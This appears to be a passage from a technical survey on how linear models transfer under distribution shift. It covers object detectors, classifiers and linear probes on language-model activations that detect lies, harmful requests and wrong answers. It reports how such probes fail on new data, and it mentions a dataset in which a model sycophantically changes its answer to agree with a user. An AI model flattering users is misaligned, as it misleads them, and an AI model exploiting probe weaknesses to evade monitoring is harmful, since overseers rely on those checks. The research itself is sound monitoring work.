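LeJeune and colleagues measured the squared error of object detectors that predict the coordinates of boxes around objects. The detectors were trained on one image collection (COCO) and all did worse on another (VOC), and their errors on the two collections were approximately linearly related. For one detector with 512 final features, the 100 directions of greatest variance contained about 96% of the feature variance in each collection, and these directions largely overlapped between the collections. This is consistent with the subspace explanation, but the theory assumes that all models share the same features, and each detector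 has its own.

#### Classification

A linear classifier's errors depend on the direction of its coefficient vector but not on its length. For centred Gaussian inputs, its error rate $R$ is the angle between true and fitted scores divided by $\pi$, where the cosine of this angle is their correlation. With the same estimates as before, this gives

$$\tan(\pi R_T) = \sqrt{\bar t/t_\beta}\;\tan(\pi R_S).$$

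Source error now predicts target error even if $t_\beta \neq \bar t$. Each error depends only on the ratio of noise to signal, and the shift multiplies that ratio by a constant. If the target's variance along $\beta$ is a quarter of its average variance, a source error of 5% becomes 9.8% and one of 10% becomes 18.3%. Plotting the logarithm of the target ratio against that of the source ratio gives a straight line with a slope of 1, on a scale very close to the one Miller and colleagues used.

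The lines in regression and classification therefore have different causes. In regression, a line requires the shift to affect the signal and the noise in the same way, except in directions that the source lacks. In classification, a change in how much the features vary along $\beta$ moves the whole line.

LeJeune and colleagues show that logistic loss and hinge loss, two common training losses, do not have such a relation even where the error rate does, so they recommend choosing models by error rate. They also trained networks to separate even from odd digits in MNIST and tested them on a harder collection of handwritten digits. Each type of network followed its own curve, and the theory fitted all but one type well. This is only modest support for the theory, because they chose two free parameters for each curve.

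#### Lines under model shift

A straight line does not rule out model shift. With equal-variance features, a penalty tuned on the source and $\|\beta_S\|=1$, the earlier formula for ridge regression gives

$$\text{target risk} = \kappa^2 + (1-2\kappa\cos\theta)(1-\text{source risk}),$$

where $\kappa$ is again the length of $\beta_T$ relative to $\beta_S$ and $\theta$ the angle between them. This is also a straight line as the sample grows, with slope $2\kappa\cos\theta-1$. For $\beta_T = 0.4\beta_S$ the slope is −0.2, so the better a model does on the source, the worse it does on the target.

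In practice, the relation often does not hold. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% source accuracy had accuracies from about 50% to 95% on tissue images from a new hospital. In the census and traffic data described earlier, source accuracy predicted target accuracy much less well where model shift dominated. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) reports spurious predictions of performance under shift for models trained on uncurated text embeddings of tabular data.

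### Linear probes on language models

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers use probes to detect, for example, false statements or harmful requests. The language model doesn't change while the probe is trained, so the probe is the kind of linear model described above, and it often has more features than training cases.

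In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, which has 8,192 activations at each layer. Five datasets contained different types of true and false statements, such as empirical, logical and fictional. In a sixth, the model either changed its answer to agree with a user or kept it. In a seventh, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements counted as lies.

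Every probe had an AUC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes for the five ordinary types also worked well on each other's data, but their AUC fell to about 0.55 (chance is 0.5) on the last two datasets. A probe trained on the inverted lies had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it mostly ranked them backwards. A single probe trained on all the data did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probes.

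The same texts can also produce different shifts in different models. On the answers that deferred to users, probes trained on ordinary statements had an AUC of 0.74 before the 70-billion-parameter model's final training as a chat assistant and 0.62 after it.

#### Comparing probes in the directions that matter

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, predict transfer from the angle between the source probe $b_S$ and a probe $b_T$ trained on the target. They weight the angle by the target covariance:

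$$\cos_T = \frac{b_S^\top\Sigma_T\,b_T}{\|b_S\|_{\Sigma_T}\,\|b_T\|_{\Sigma_T}} .$$

This is closely related to the gap term. Multiplying a probe by a positive constant does not change its AUC. If $b_T$ is the best linear predictor on the target and $\cos_T$ is positive, the best multiple of $b_S$ has an excess squared error of $(1-\cos_T^2)\,\|b_T\|^2_{\Sigma_T}$.

Across 24 datasets and three language models, $\cos_T$ explained more than 93% of the variation in target AUC in every condition. The ordinary cosine, which treats all directions alike, explained as little as 6%. This is because the activations vary mostly in a small number of directions (fewer than 100 in the truthfulness data), so two probes can differ greatly in the other directions and still make nearly the same predictions.

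Ying and colleagues prove that the AUC is roughly $0.5 + 0.56\cos_T$ for balanced Gaussian classes that the best probe separates well, except when the cosine is near 1. The fit is worse for unbalanced classes and for probes that join the two class means. The method also needs labelled target data, which an analyst could use to measure the AUC directly, so it is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one.

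#### Probes for wrong answers

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict which of a language model's answers were wrong. Most were small neural networks that took the model's activations as input. Linear probes could be substantially less robust, depending on how they were trained. All the probes in the main comparison used 1,800 training examples. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the answers and 0 is chance.

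| Training data | Middle layer, short answers | Top layer, short answers | Middle layer, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Many other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

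For short answers, the probability that the language model assigned to its own answer scored 0.57 with no training, better than any of these probes scored outside the dataset it was trained on.

A probe's score on its own dataset poorly predicted how well its design would transfer to other tasks. Averaged over two language models, a probe that used the mean activation over the answer scored 0.58 on its own dataset, and one that used only the last token scored 0.57. When trained on a different task, they scored 0.25 and 0.09, respectively.

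#### What caused the losses

Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes still worked when trained and tested on the same distribution. They infer that the relation between activations and correctness appears to change between distributions, which would be model shift. But probes trained separately on each distribution could also work under pure covariate shift.

Suppose two features each equal $y$ in the source, while in the target the first equals $y$ and the second equals $-y$. The shortest coefficient vector that fits the source is $(0.5,\,0.5)$, and the shortest one that fits the target is $(0.5,\,-0.5)$. Each of these probes is perfect on its own population and outputs zero for every case in the other. Yet the relation has not changed, because $y$ equals the first feature in both populations. The source data do not determine which feature to use. Training on both populations gives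 $(1,\,0)$, which is perfect on both.

Something similar seems to have happened with truthfulness, since the joint probe of Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues worked on all their datasets with one linear rule. More varied training data may therefore remove the need for a separate probe for each use. Stacey and colleagues' results do not settle whether this holds for wrong answers, and they acknowledge that their shifts mix several changes, including answer length, topic and difficulty.

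Other recent studies report large losses without separating the two shifts:

- *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes for harmful inputs. Accuracy was above 98% on data like the training data and 15 to 99 points lower on other datasets. The paper blames superficial patterns in the training data.
- *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) measured a drop of about 38% for probes that grade language learners' proficiency, and attributes it to features that track language and topic.
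- *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes struggled with long contexts and conversations of several turns.

Features that merely correlate with the label can cause such losses under either shift. Comparing outcomes on inputs common to both populations would be hard here, because with thousands of activations a classifier can probably tell source texts from target texts almost perfectly, which leaves hardly any common inputs. An analyst could apply the method to a few summaries of the activations instead, but the split would then depend on the choice of summaries.

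Experiments on shift are easier to interpret when they change one thing at a time. *Legible Failures* (2026) trained probes to detect when a language model had mixed up which item belongs with which in its prompt. It then tested the frozen probes with new vocabulary, new distracting text or more interfering items. On all six language models, the probe did better than the model's own confidence under each change, by 0.10 on average. The task stayed the same, so this is evidence of robustness to changes in the inputs, not to a change in what the label means.
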